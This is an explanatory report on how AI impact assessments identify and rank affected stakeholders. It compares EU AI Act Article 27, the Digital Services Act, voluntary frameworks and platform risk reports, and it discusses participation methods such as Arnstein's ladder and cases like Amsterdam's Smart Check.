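A smaller grid would help. Describing a failure as repeated or egregious made no detectable difference to the kinds of harm in the answers. Dropping both distinctions would reduce the grid from 16 columns to 4, though clearer wording might have made the distinctions more useful. A team could also correct the list of groups in the row headings before generating any harms, since a dozen groups take a minute to read.

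Software could rank the harms by severity, as one interviewee wanted, but another asked whose values the scores would reflect. Buçinca and colleagues are rightly wary of automating the ranking, because a low score could hide a group as effectively as leaving it out of the analysis.

Long lists have one political advantage. An interviewee imagined telling an executive that a system had 700 legal issues and getting a bigger budget for lawyers. But that number would depend largely on how many answers the team had requested for each cell, so requesting twice as many would produce a larger total even though the system was no more dangerous.

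The interviewees disagreed about when a team should use such a tool. Some thought it would help people who had no idea where to start, while others worried that teams would copy its answers into their assessments without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues recommend it mainly as a second check, after the team has made its own list. The team can then see which groups the software added and which it missed.

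## Which affected people must an assessment consider?

Few organisations have a legal duty to assess whom their AI systems affect, and the widest definitions of affected people appear in voluntary guidance. The table compares six of the main instruments.

| Instrument | Who carries it out | People beyond users | Consultation | Who sees the result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
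| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that score credit or assess life and health insurance | Required, if the system's use is likely to affect them | Optional | A regulator, plus a public summary for many public bodies | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | The largest online platforms and search engines | Required indirectly, through effects on rights | Expected "where appropriate" | The European Commission, auditors and later the public | In force |
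| HUDERIA | Anyone who chooses to | Included | Part of the method | The organisation decides | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Anyone who chooses to | Included | No duty | The organisation decides | Voluntary |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Anyone who chooses to | Included | Recommended | The organisation decides | Voluntary |
| Microsoft's impact assessment template | Microsoft's own teams | Included | Not required by the template | Reviewers inside the company | Company policy |

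### Article 27 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 27* comes closest to requiring a stakeholder list. Before first using certain high-risk systems, a deployer must record the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected". It must also describe the risks to those categories and say what it will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain.

The article covers affected people whether or not they use the system. A European police force that plans to run face searches should therefore list the people whose photos are in its database. It could argue that a false match is unlikely to affect any one of them, but the article also covers groups, and over thousands of searches a false match is likely to affect somebody in the group.

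Article 27 covers only the effects of a system's use, so it leaves out people harmed while a developer builds the system, such as authors whose books become training data and moderators who label violent videos. It also leaves out most job applicants. The Act treats hiring software as high-risk, but a supermarket that uses it to reject applicants doesn't have to carry out this assessment, because the supermarket is neither a public body nor a lender.

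Deployers don't have to consult anyone on the list. A recital, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty, says only that they could involve representatives of affected groups. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU wants affected people to have enough influence to stop a deployment.

### A moving timetable

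Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* notes that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date. The law postponed the duty to 2 December 2027. The final text from the Council of the European Union explains that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up their regulators.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it after the new date. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A city that already uses a welfare algorithm could therefore have until then to list the people the algorithm affects.

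On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, with comments open until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The questionnaire's wording could matter as much as the article's, since the teams at the audio-streaming company mostly described harms to the two groups named on their form.

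The Omnibus also lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, which European privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. This saves work, but that assessment starts with the people whose data the system processes, and the daughter who pays for her father's care may not be among them. Deployers can reuse only the parts that already meet a duty under Article 27, so copying a list of data subjects shouldn't be enough when the system affects other people.

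### Large platforms start from rights

The Digital Services Act applies its risk rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). These companies must assess their risks every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

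Article 34 of the Digital Services Act lists rights instead of people. Companies must look for "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, according to an extract published by the EU's rights agency, FRA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). The rights listed include privacy, free expression, media pluralism and non-discrimination, and the list is not exhaustive.

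Going through a list of rights is a risky way to look for overlooked people, because a company can discuss free expression at length while considering only the people who post. Facebook's assessment of its effects in Myanmar went through such a list and never mentioned the refugees.

Recital 90 of the Act would help if companies followed it. According to Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 90*, they should test their assumptions with "the groups most impacted" and, where appropriate, involve representatives of users and of other groups their services could affect. The recital mentions those other groups separately from users, so a company that consults only its users has not followed it.

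### Voluntary guidance is broader

HUDERIA is a method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was developed by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. CECU credits the method with involving stakeholders and allowing for a project to be stopped, but notes that its tools for engaging people are still in development.

The US standards agency NIST has a framework for managing AI risks. According to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), the framework suggests that organisations assess benefits and harms to individuals, groups, organisations and society. Its definition of affected people includes those who never interact with the system, which makes it one of the clearest for a harm analysis. The framework also recommends collecting feedback from outside the team.

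ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals and societies. Its companion, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for organisations that want their management of AI certified. These organisations must assess effects on people's legal position and life opportunities, among other things, but certification is normally voluntary.

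Microsoft's impact assessment template, published in 2022, has teams list the stakeholders for each intended use of a system, along with the possible benefits and harms to each. It is more practical than most laws because every stakeholder gets a row, so an empty cell is easy to spot. But the company can change the template at any time, and outsiders don't normally see the completed forms.

### Laws that protect non-users without a stakeholder list

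California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. It mainly addresses *catastrophic risk*, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach.

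These laws protect people who aren't users too. But they wouldn't cover Robert Williams's arrest, however powerful the software, because the arrest harmed too few people and involved none of the listed dangers. Pollution from a data centre's turbines isn't a listed danger either.

Lawmakers can also ban a harmful use outright. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers "nudifier" apps and, as Orrick explains, other systems that could foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. This protects people like the girls in Almendralejo without relying on an app's developer to think of them. A ban works well when a use is almost always harmful, but it wouldn't suit a music recommender, which helps some songwriters and hurts others.

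### Would a songwriter appear in the assessment?

For example, a songwriter's song might drop from tenth place to thirtieth after a music service updates its recommender. She might have no creator account or contract with the service because her publisher handles the rights.

| Instrument | Does it apply to the service? | Would it bring the songwriter into view? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | No, because recommending music is not a listed high-risk use | No |
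| EU Digital Services Act | Yes for YouTube, but probably not for a service that only licenses songs from labels | Perhaps, if the company considers artistic freedom or discrimination |
| HUDERIA | If the service chooses it | Perhaps, if the team sees an effect on her rights |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | If the service chooses it | Probably, if the team looks beyond listeners and labels |
| NIST framework | If the service chooses it | Yes, since affected people need not interact with the system |
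| Microsoft's template | Only if Microsoft built the recommender, or the service borrowed the form | Yes, if the team thinks of her when it fills in the rows |
| California's and New York's frontier laws | No, unless the service also develops a frontier model | No |

The service can therefore ignore the instruments most likely to include the songwriter. Even YouTube could write a defensible assessment under the Digital Services Act without mentioning her, because Article 34 does not list a right to earn a living from music.

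An assessor who knows the usual stakeholders of a music recommender would consider the people who make the music. The assessment form could also include a question about who earns money when somebody plays a recommended song. The answers would include songwriters, session musicians with a share of royalties, and publishers, even if nobody on the team knew how the music business works.

### What do completed assessments contain?

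No deployer has yet had to complete an Article 27 assessment, so the best public evidence comes from large platforms. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation, reviewed three annual rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) found that each report was over 100 pages long, but none covered the full range of rights protected by EU law.

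TikTok, for example, rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining which rights were most affected or how. A single rating for all rights doesn't show whether the company considered people who don't use TikTok. The law requires the platforms to consider their recommendation algorithms, but ECNL also found that they gave no information about them, an omission that matters most to producers.

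The reports contain little about consultation. X named a few civil society groups, but most of the outsiders it engaged with were governments and law enforcement authorities. Facebook listed topics on which it had collected feedback, such as women's safety, but not what people had told it or what it did in response. The digital rights group CDT and others had asked platforms to publish this information in a joint statement (CDT, 2024). A company may have consulted more people than it reported, but outsiders cannot check.

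Some of the published figures concern people whose posts the platforms removed or demoted:

- **YouTube** reversed 247,357 moderation decisions after 483,750 complaints in the first half of 2025, or 51%.
- **TikTok** restored about 1.3 million items after more than 3 million complaints in the same period, or 43%.
- **X** reported that authors appealed about 2% of the posts whose reach it had restricted with a label, and that it overturned 1% of those decisions. It took this to mean that the labels were about 99% accurate.

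ECNL treats the reversals at YouTube and TikTok as a high error rate and contrasts them with TikTok's claim that its automated moderation is over 98% accurate. The figures are compatible, because appealed removals, like appealed insurance refusals, aren't typical of the rest. But hundreds of thousands of reversals are still a lot of harm for a risk report to leave unexplained. X's figure is the weakest of the three because it doesn't show whether the 98% of restricted posts that nobody appealed were labelled correctly.

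ECNL campaigns for more consultation and judged the reports against its own recommendations, so it wasn't a neutral examiner. Its review covered only five platforms and focused on which rights they assessed instead of counting the groups they named. The review is fairly good evidence that the reports are vague, but only indirect evidence that they omit indirect stakeholders.

Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in how platforms handled risks to elections and public debate between the first two published sets of reports. The European Board for Digital Services must summarise the main risks each year, and *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) calls the Board's first summary largely a descriptive compilation. A summary of that kind is unlikely to add groups that platforms left out.

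### Designing a better template

A clearer form might help. Bogucka and colleagues report that there were 38 methods for assessing AI's impact by 2021, and that earlier reviews had found many forms used unfamiliar terms or covered only some kinds of impact. The researchers, most of them at Nokia Bell Labs, set out to design a single report template that would satisfy the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

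The researchers first went through the three texts with two compliance experts, who helped sort the requirements into topics. Then 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts from a large technology company reviewed the template in individual half-hour sessions, and the researchers revised it four times. They initially wanted a report to be complete and to cover a system's broader effects on society. After hearing the reviewers' comments, they also wanted the template to suit different uses of AI and to be usable by people in different jobs.

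To test the template, the team used it to write a report on software that monitors employees' behaviour in company meetings to improve the meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared this report with one based on the usual structure of existing assessments. They found the new report broader and more complete, and gave it average scores between 3.87 and 4.12 out of 5 on the four aims. Both reports did well on adaptability. Participants also wanted to use the template while designing a system, not just for compliance before launch.

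The study is good evidence that practitioners can find a legally grounded form useful, but much weaker evidence that using it helps them find overlooked people, because everyone who shaped or rated the form was a practitioner or compliance expert. Some of them presumably attend meetings like the monitored ones, but nobody recruited them to speak as monitored employees. An employee with a facial tic, or a customer who joins a call from another firm, might have noticed a harm that all 13 raters missed. A better test would give teams different templates for the same system, then compare the teams' lists with what such people report.

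Some evidence suggests that the design of an impact assessment template influences which risks people perceive and whom they hold responsible for harm. Johnson and Heidari found this in a study, cited by Bogucka and colleagues, in which students played different roles in an organisation and used three templates.

### Should the law prescribe a list?

A prescribed list would be easy to follow and enforce. If a form has a row for people who depend financially on a decision subject, a bank's team doesn't have to think of a loan applicant's children unprompted. A regulator can also compare fifty banks' entries in that row and question the bank that left it blank. Article 27's wording is open, so a bank that lists only "customers" can claim it has done its duty, and the regulator has to argue about who else was likely to be affected.

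The main danger is that teams stop thinking when they reach the end of the list. CECU reports that many assessors treat the exercise as a bureaucratic formality, with closed questionnaires and little reflection. Its evidence comes from documents and interviews with ten experts, so it can't show how common this is, but the finding fits what happened at the streaming company. Lists also go out of date, and one written in 2020 would probably not have included people whose voices others can clone.

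Facilitators might reduce the danger. CECU found that guided pilots of rights assessments encouraged people from different fields to reflect together, whereas less supervised assessments were often superficial. But the pilots took place under optimal conditions, and a small town that buys one benefits system may be unable to afford a facilitator.

A short compulsory list seems better than open wording alone, provided that it names roles instead of particular groups. A role such as "people about whom the system makes a decision" will still make sense when the technology changes, and it covers both the job applicant and Robert Williams. The form should also have blank rows and a question about how the team looked for people to put in them. The Commission could still add the list and the blank rows with their question to its questionnaire before the final version.

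## How long should the list be, and who decides?

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users also affects their families, colleagues and teachers, the people who wrote its training data, and anyone who lives near the power plants that supply it. An analyst who uses the wide definition of a stakeholder could end up listing everyone, which wouldn't help in deciding what to fix. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) concede that listing every indirect stakeholder can seem intractable and that no formula determines whom to put first.

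Two people need separate rows in the list only if the system could harm them differently or if they need different remedies. With the AI tool for doctors' notes, a pharmacist and a home carer can share a row because both rely on the dose in the notes and one check protects them both. A patient who can read her notes and a patient with dementia need separate rows, because inviting patients to correct their notes protects only the one who can read them. On this basis, the tool would probably need a few dozen rows, however many clinics buy it.

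A team can start the list by grouping people according to how harm reaches them, for instance through training data or another person's decision. It can then split any group whose members differ in an important way, as the "residents near the power plant" did in Southaven.

### When to stop looking

Interviewers often stop when further interviews raise no new themes, a point they call *saturation*. Ajmani and colleagues judged that they had reached it after 12 interviews.

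A team can check its own judgement with an estimate that the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed:

chance that the next mention is new ≈ kinds mentioned exactly once / all mentions

Suppose the notes team has recorded 60 mentions of harm, and six kinds of harm have come up only once. The chance that the next mention will be a new kind is about 6/60, or 10%, so the team should keep going. If it later has 150 mentions and three kinds have come up only once, the chance falls to about 2%.

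The estimate assumes that the next source resembles the earlier ones, so a team that has interviewed only clinic staff can't use it to tell whether other groups would report different harms. A better rule is to stop when a different method, such as reading complaints or tracing the data, adds no new kind of harm. Even then, the team should follow up any severe harm that only one person mentioned.

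### Whose harm comes first?

A team that can't deal with every harm at once has to decide which to address first. A 2012 United Nations guide to its principles on business and human rights tells companies to start with the most severe harms. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and how far the harm can be undone. A harm can count as severe on any one of these grounds, so a grave injury to one person need not come after a nuisance to thousands.

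Many companies also score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. For the notes tool, a fatal dosing error might score 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, which makes 5. An embarrassing mistake in a letter might score 2 and 4, which makes 8, so it would rank above the fatal error. The UN guide doesn't allow companies to give a severe harm less priority only because it is unlikely.

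The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) uses the same three tests of severity but gives more weight to likelihood. The OECD advises companies to monitor both rare, severe risks and common, milder ones, and to respond to whichever they consider most significant at the time. The company therefore decides, although the OECD recommends involving workers, unions and other stakeholders in the ranking and publishing the reasons for it. OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, welcomes the risk-based approach but complains in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the text fails to identify AI's many human and environmental risks.

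Another approach is to start with the people least able to refuse the system or recover from its harms. Ziems and colleagues suggest asking who has little voice in the design and who is most likely to suffer, now and later. This is especially useful when two groups face the same harm. A wrong dose is equally dangerous for everyone, but a patient who can't question the label, or has no other clinic nearby, needs protection sooner.

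None of these ways of ordering the list removes anyone from it. Under the UN's principles, a company that has dealt with the most severe harms has to move on to the next most severe.

### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Managers often learn a different way to rank stakeholders. In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that a stakeholder's *salience*, meaning the priority managers give to its claims, depends on three attributes:

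- **Power:** the stakeholder can make the company do something it otherwise wouldn't.
- **Legitimacy:** people regard the claim as proper.
- **Urgency:** the claim is important to the stakeholder and can't wait.

Managers give a stakeholder more attention the more of these attributes they perceive in it. They put stakeholders with all three first, and they don't see a party with none as a stakeholder.

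In one of the OECD's scenarios, a company sells software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and chat messages, and flags those who often criticise their employer. One customer, which has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting, installs the software in a warehouse and uses the results when deciding to dismiss employees it believes are organising a union.

Suppose a manager at the software company had ranked the stakeholders before the sale.

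| Group | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Attributes | What the group could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Yes, it can cancel | Yes, it has a contract | Yes, it wants delivery this month | 3 | Some time and money |
| Investors | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | Part of one sale's profit |
| The labour regulator | Yes | Yes | No, it has not opened an inquiry | 2 | Nothing directly |
| Warehouse workers | No | Doubtful, since they have no dealings with the company | No, they haven't heard of the software | 0 or 1 | Their jobs |

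The workers come last because they are powerless and don't yet know what is coming, but ranking by severity puts them first. Losing a job is grave for a household, and the UN guide points out that delay makes the harm harder to put right, because someone who has moved away to find work can't easily return to the old job.

Suppose the workers find out and complain to a newspaper. Their claim looks urgent and legitimate, so they have two attributes. If a large union then threatens a boycott, they have three. They have moved from the bottom of the table to the top, although the software could have cost them their jobs all along.

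In fairness to Mitchell and colleagues, they wanted the model to explain whom managers do pay attention to, not whom they ought to protect. Managers also have practical reasons to use it, since their time is limited and a company that neglects its customers and regulators may not last long enough to protect anyone. The model can even help the workers by showing that they need a powerful ally, such as the regulator. A team can therefore use salience to predict who could block or support a remedy, but should use severity to decide who needs one.

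The OECD ranks risks by severity and likelihood and calls the most significant ones "most salient", which makes the two methods easy to confuse. In a meeting about "salient stakeholders", one person may be thinking of the warehouse workers and another of the customer.

### Arnstein's ladder

Putting people on a list doesn't give them any influence. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes eight levels of influence, based on US programmes for poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for one of them, Model Cities. The table applies her ladder to a city that wants to use software to score benefit claims.

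| Rung | Arnstein's category | What the city might do |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Let a claimants' organisation run the programme |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Give claimants most of the seats on the board that approves the software |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate the rules with claimants |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Give claimants two of twelve seats |
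| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Survey claimants and promise nothing |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Send out a leaflet after buying the software |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Offer claimants a class on overcoming their fear of algorithms |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Appoint claimants to a committee in order to advertise their support |

Arnstein thought informing and consulting people could be legitimate steps towards full participation, but were a sham if officials went no further. At a meeting in New Haven, angry residents asked why they had been left out of drafting a funding proposal. The organisers responded by calling for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, which one observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

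Even an honest survey can mislead if people don't know what they could ask for. Many surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein thought many had asked for something small because they thought they might get it, and might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. A city has the same problem if it asks claimants to choose between two versions of its scoring software without mentioning that it could use no software at all.

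Participation also takes up people's time. In Providence, Rhode Island, almost all the residents' representatives at one planning meeting were attending three to five meetings a week. Some neighbourhoods had so many surveys that residents demanded a fee. One woman complained that the interviewer earned $3 an hour while "my washing doesn't get done that day".

Critics of AI projects now call superficial involvement *participation-washing*. Ajmani and colleagues cite a review by Corbett and others, which found many projects that tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. Few companies involve non-users at all, so many of the people an AI system affects aren't even consulted.

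Participation on a low rung can still be useful. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit services instead. Arnstein counts this as consultation, even though it changed the project. Her ladder measures who holds power, so a team also has to ask what the participation changed.

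### Making consultation count

Payment is the simplest remedy for unpaid work. Ajmani and colleagues gave each interviewee a $25 gift card for about an hour of their time. Teams should check how payment affects people on benefits, because some schemes may count it as income. Payment makes participation fairer but doesn't give anyone more influence.

**A standing body** can learn how a system works and remember what officials promised last year. Arnstein warned that a few hand-picked members are easy to outvote, especially if they answer to no one in the community. How much members achieve depends largely on whether technical advisers and an organised community support them. A standing body can also oversee complaints after launch. The UN guide recommends joint oversight by the company and affected groups when trust is low or the risks are significant. Members who know the community could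 help interpret complaint figures, since a fall may mean that the company has improved or that people have given up on complaining.

Representatives can help when a team can't reach affected people directly. The OECD suggests unions, human rights defenders and civil-society groups. But outsiders may misjudge what the affected people think. A study of AI in welfare decisions found that people who don't receive benefits consistently overestimate how far recipients trust AI, even when rewarded for accuracy (summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*). Representatives should therefore be able to show how they know what the group wants.

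A right to stop the project gives people the most protection, but it can let one group block something that another needs. It is easiest to justify for people who face severe, irreversible harm. For milder harms, a right to a public answer before launch may be enough.

The same welfare study found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly and didn't overcome their basic rejection of AI. A city that has already decided to use the software may offer appeals as its main concession, even though claimants object to the software itself.

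### What did participation change in Amsterdam?

Consultation can fall short even when a city takes it seriously, as it did in Amsterdam. The city developed Smart Check, software meant to identify potentially fraudulent welfare applications. It consulted academics, adjusted the system after early tests found ethnic bias, and sought the views of a council of welfare recipients, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The system still showed some biases in a pilot on real applications, including one against women, and the city abandoned it, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports.

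The recipients' feedback evidently didn't make the software fair, but that is a weak argument against consulting them. A council can't see a statistical bias that appears only after the software has scored many applications, but it can say whether claimants should face such scoring at all, a question that bias tests don't settle. A team needs both kinds of evidence, and it needs the council's answer before it spends as much as Amsterdam did, which Lighthouse Reports puts at hundreds of thousands of euros.

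Other projects show clearer benefits, though mostly for design or analysis. Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which parents helped designers understand possible shortcomings of child welfare algorithms. Ombudsman staff pointed out a hazard in the Dutch benefits software Avola, and Iranian charities changed the plans for their AI assistant. None of these results shows that fewer people came to harm afterwards.

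### Asking the public who should act

People can also help decide who is responsible for preventing a harm. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) uses "stakeholders" to mean those who could act, such as governments and schools, whether or not they are at risk themselves.

The researchers studied ten ways that generative AI could do harm through the news, including misinformation, unemployment and addiction. They ran two surveys in the United States:

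1. Forty people each read three short stories about such harms, which GPT-4 had written. After each story, they named four people or organisations that could help prevent the harm, and what each should do.
2. The researchers merged similar answers and removed those that policy couldn't implement. That left 228 pairs, with 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action.
3. Another 86 people rated a random selection of the pairs. They scored their agreement from 1 to 7 and gave each pair a low, medium or high priority.

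The most frequent suggestions were not always the ones people valued most.

| Actor | Share of all 228 pairs | Share of the five highest-priority pairs for each harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

Bans and strict limits on AI tended to rank near the bottom, which helps explain the government's fall. Barnett and colleagues think this may reflect American attitudes to regulation, and suggest repeating the study in Europe.

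The idea that technology companies should need users' consent to train personalisation algorithms came up only once in the first survey. In the second survey, it was among the highest priorities for preventing a loss of control, with an average agreement of 6.24. A team that kept only the popular suggestions would have discarded it.

Surveying more people of the same kind would probably have added few new actions. The first survey produced about 480 suggestions before merging, and 11 of the 41 actions appeared only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next suggestion had about a 2% chance of containing a new action, though the merging makes this figure imprecise. But Barnett and colleagues recruited participants through a paid survey website and didn't look specifically for people at high risk, such as journalists who had lost work to AI. They acknowledge that future studies need to include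 the most vulnerable groups.

The participants also had no say in which harms to discuss. The researchers ranked possible harms using ratings from an earlier study, with this formula:

score = 0.4 × severity + 0.2 × (plausibility + magnitude + specificity to vulnerable groups)

An expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten harms, including clickbait and changing job roles, with harms that policy seemed better able to address. This was a sensible way to keep the survey useful to policymakers, but somebody who cared most about changing job roles could not restore it to the list. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and Barnett and colleagues say that they don't aim to replace policymakers.

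### When people disagree

People can disagree strongly about a proposal even when its average rating suggests mild support. The proposal that news publishers should limit their use of AI had an average agreement of 5.54 out of 7, but the standard deviation was 2.22, far above the study's average of 1.5. Answers would be about that spread out if seven in ten people gave the proposal a 7 and the rest gave it a 2. A report to policymakers should show this disagreement, because the people who object may be the ones the proposal would harm.

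Some conflicts disappear once people explain what they need, as happened in Denver. When a real conflict remains, such as when more exposure for one musician means less for another, the team has to compare what each side stands to lose. It can't rely on popular support alone. Some participants wanted governments to punish people who share false information, which Barnett and colleagues warn could lead to mass censorship.

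### People whom a list can endanger

Identifying some stakeholders harms them. An analyst studying the warehouse software might hold snowball interviews with workers and record who named whom, which is normally good practice. In the warehouse, that record would amount to a map of the union's organisers, and if the employer obtained it, it could identify them without the software.

Migrants without legal papers, people hiding from a violent partner and employees who report misconduct face similar risks. The assessment should list each group by role, such as "workers who may be organising a union", without names or numbers. An organisation they already trust can conduct the interviews and pass on only the findings. The team should decide beforehand what not to collect, since a court or an employer may later demand its notes.

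Removing names may not be enough to hide people's identities in a small group. "A night-shift worker who belongs to the union" identifies someone if only three people work nights. Ajmani and colleagues used pseudonyms and reported their 12 interviewees' demographic details only as totals, because people in the same field could easily have recognised some of them.

If the notes are kept secret, though, outsiders can't check whether the team really spoke to anyone. A reasonable compromise is to let an independent reviewer read the notes but not copy them.

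### People who cannot speak for themselves

Small children can't join a council or fill in a survey. Suppose a company makes a talking AI toy for three-year-olds. Parents are the obvious representatives because they know their children best, but they also bought the toy and may value the quiet half-hour it gives them. If a child stops asking her grandmother for stories, she can't explain what has changed, and her parents may not see a problem.

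The team could watch children play with and without the toy, and ask nursery staff and speech therapists what they notice. It could also appoint someone with no sales target to argue for the children, and give that person the authority to delay the launch. An adult with advanced dementia needs similar help, although relatives may be able to say what the person wanted before becoming ill. The team shouldn't assume that everyone in such a group is voiceless, since a seven-year-old can say a good deal about a toy, and many people with early dementia can say what they want.

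Particular caution is needed when adults speak for small children. In the welfare study, researchers could compare outsiders' guesses with what recipients said about themselves, but a three-year-old can't confirm whether her advocate is right. The team should therefore consult several adults with different interests and keep what those adults observed separate from what they inferred.
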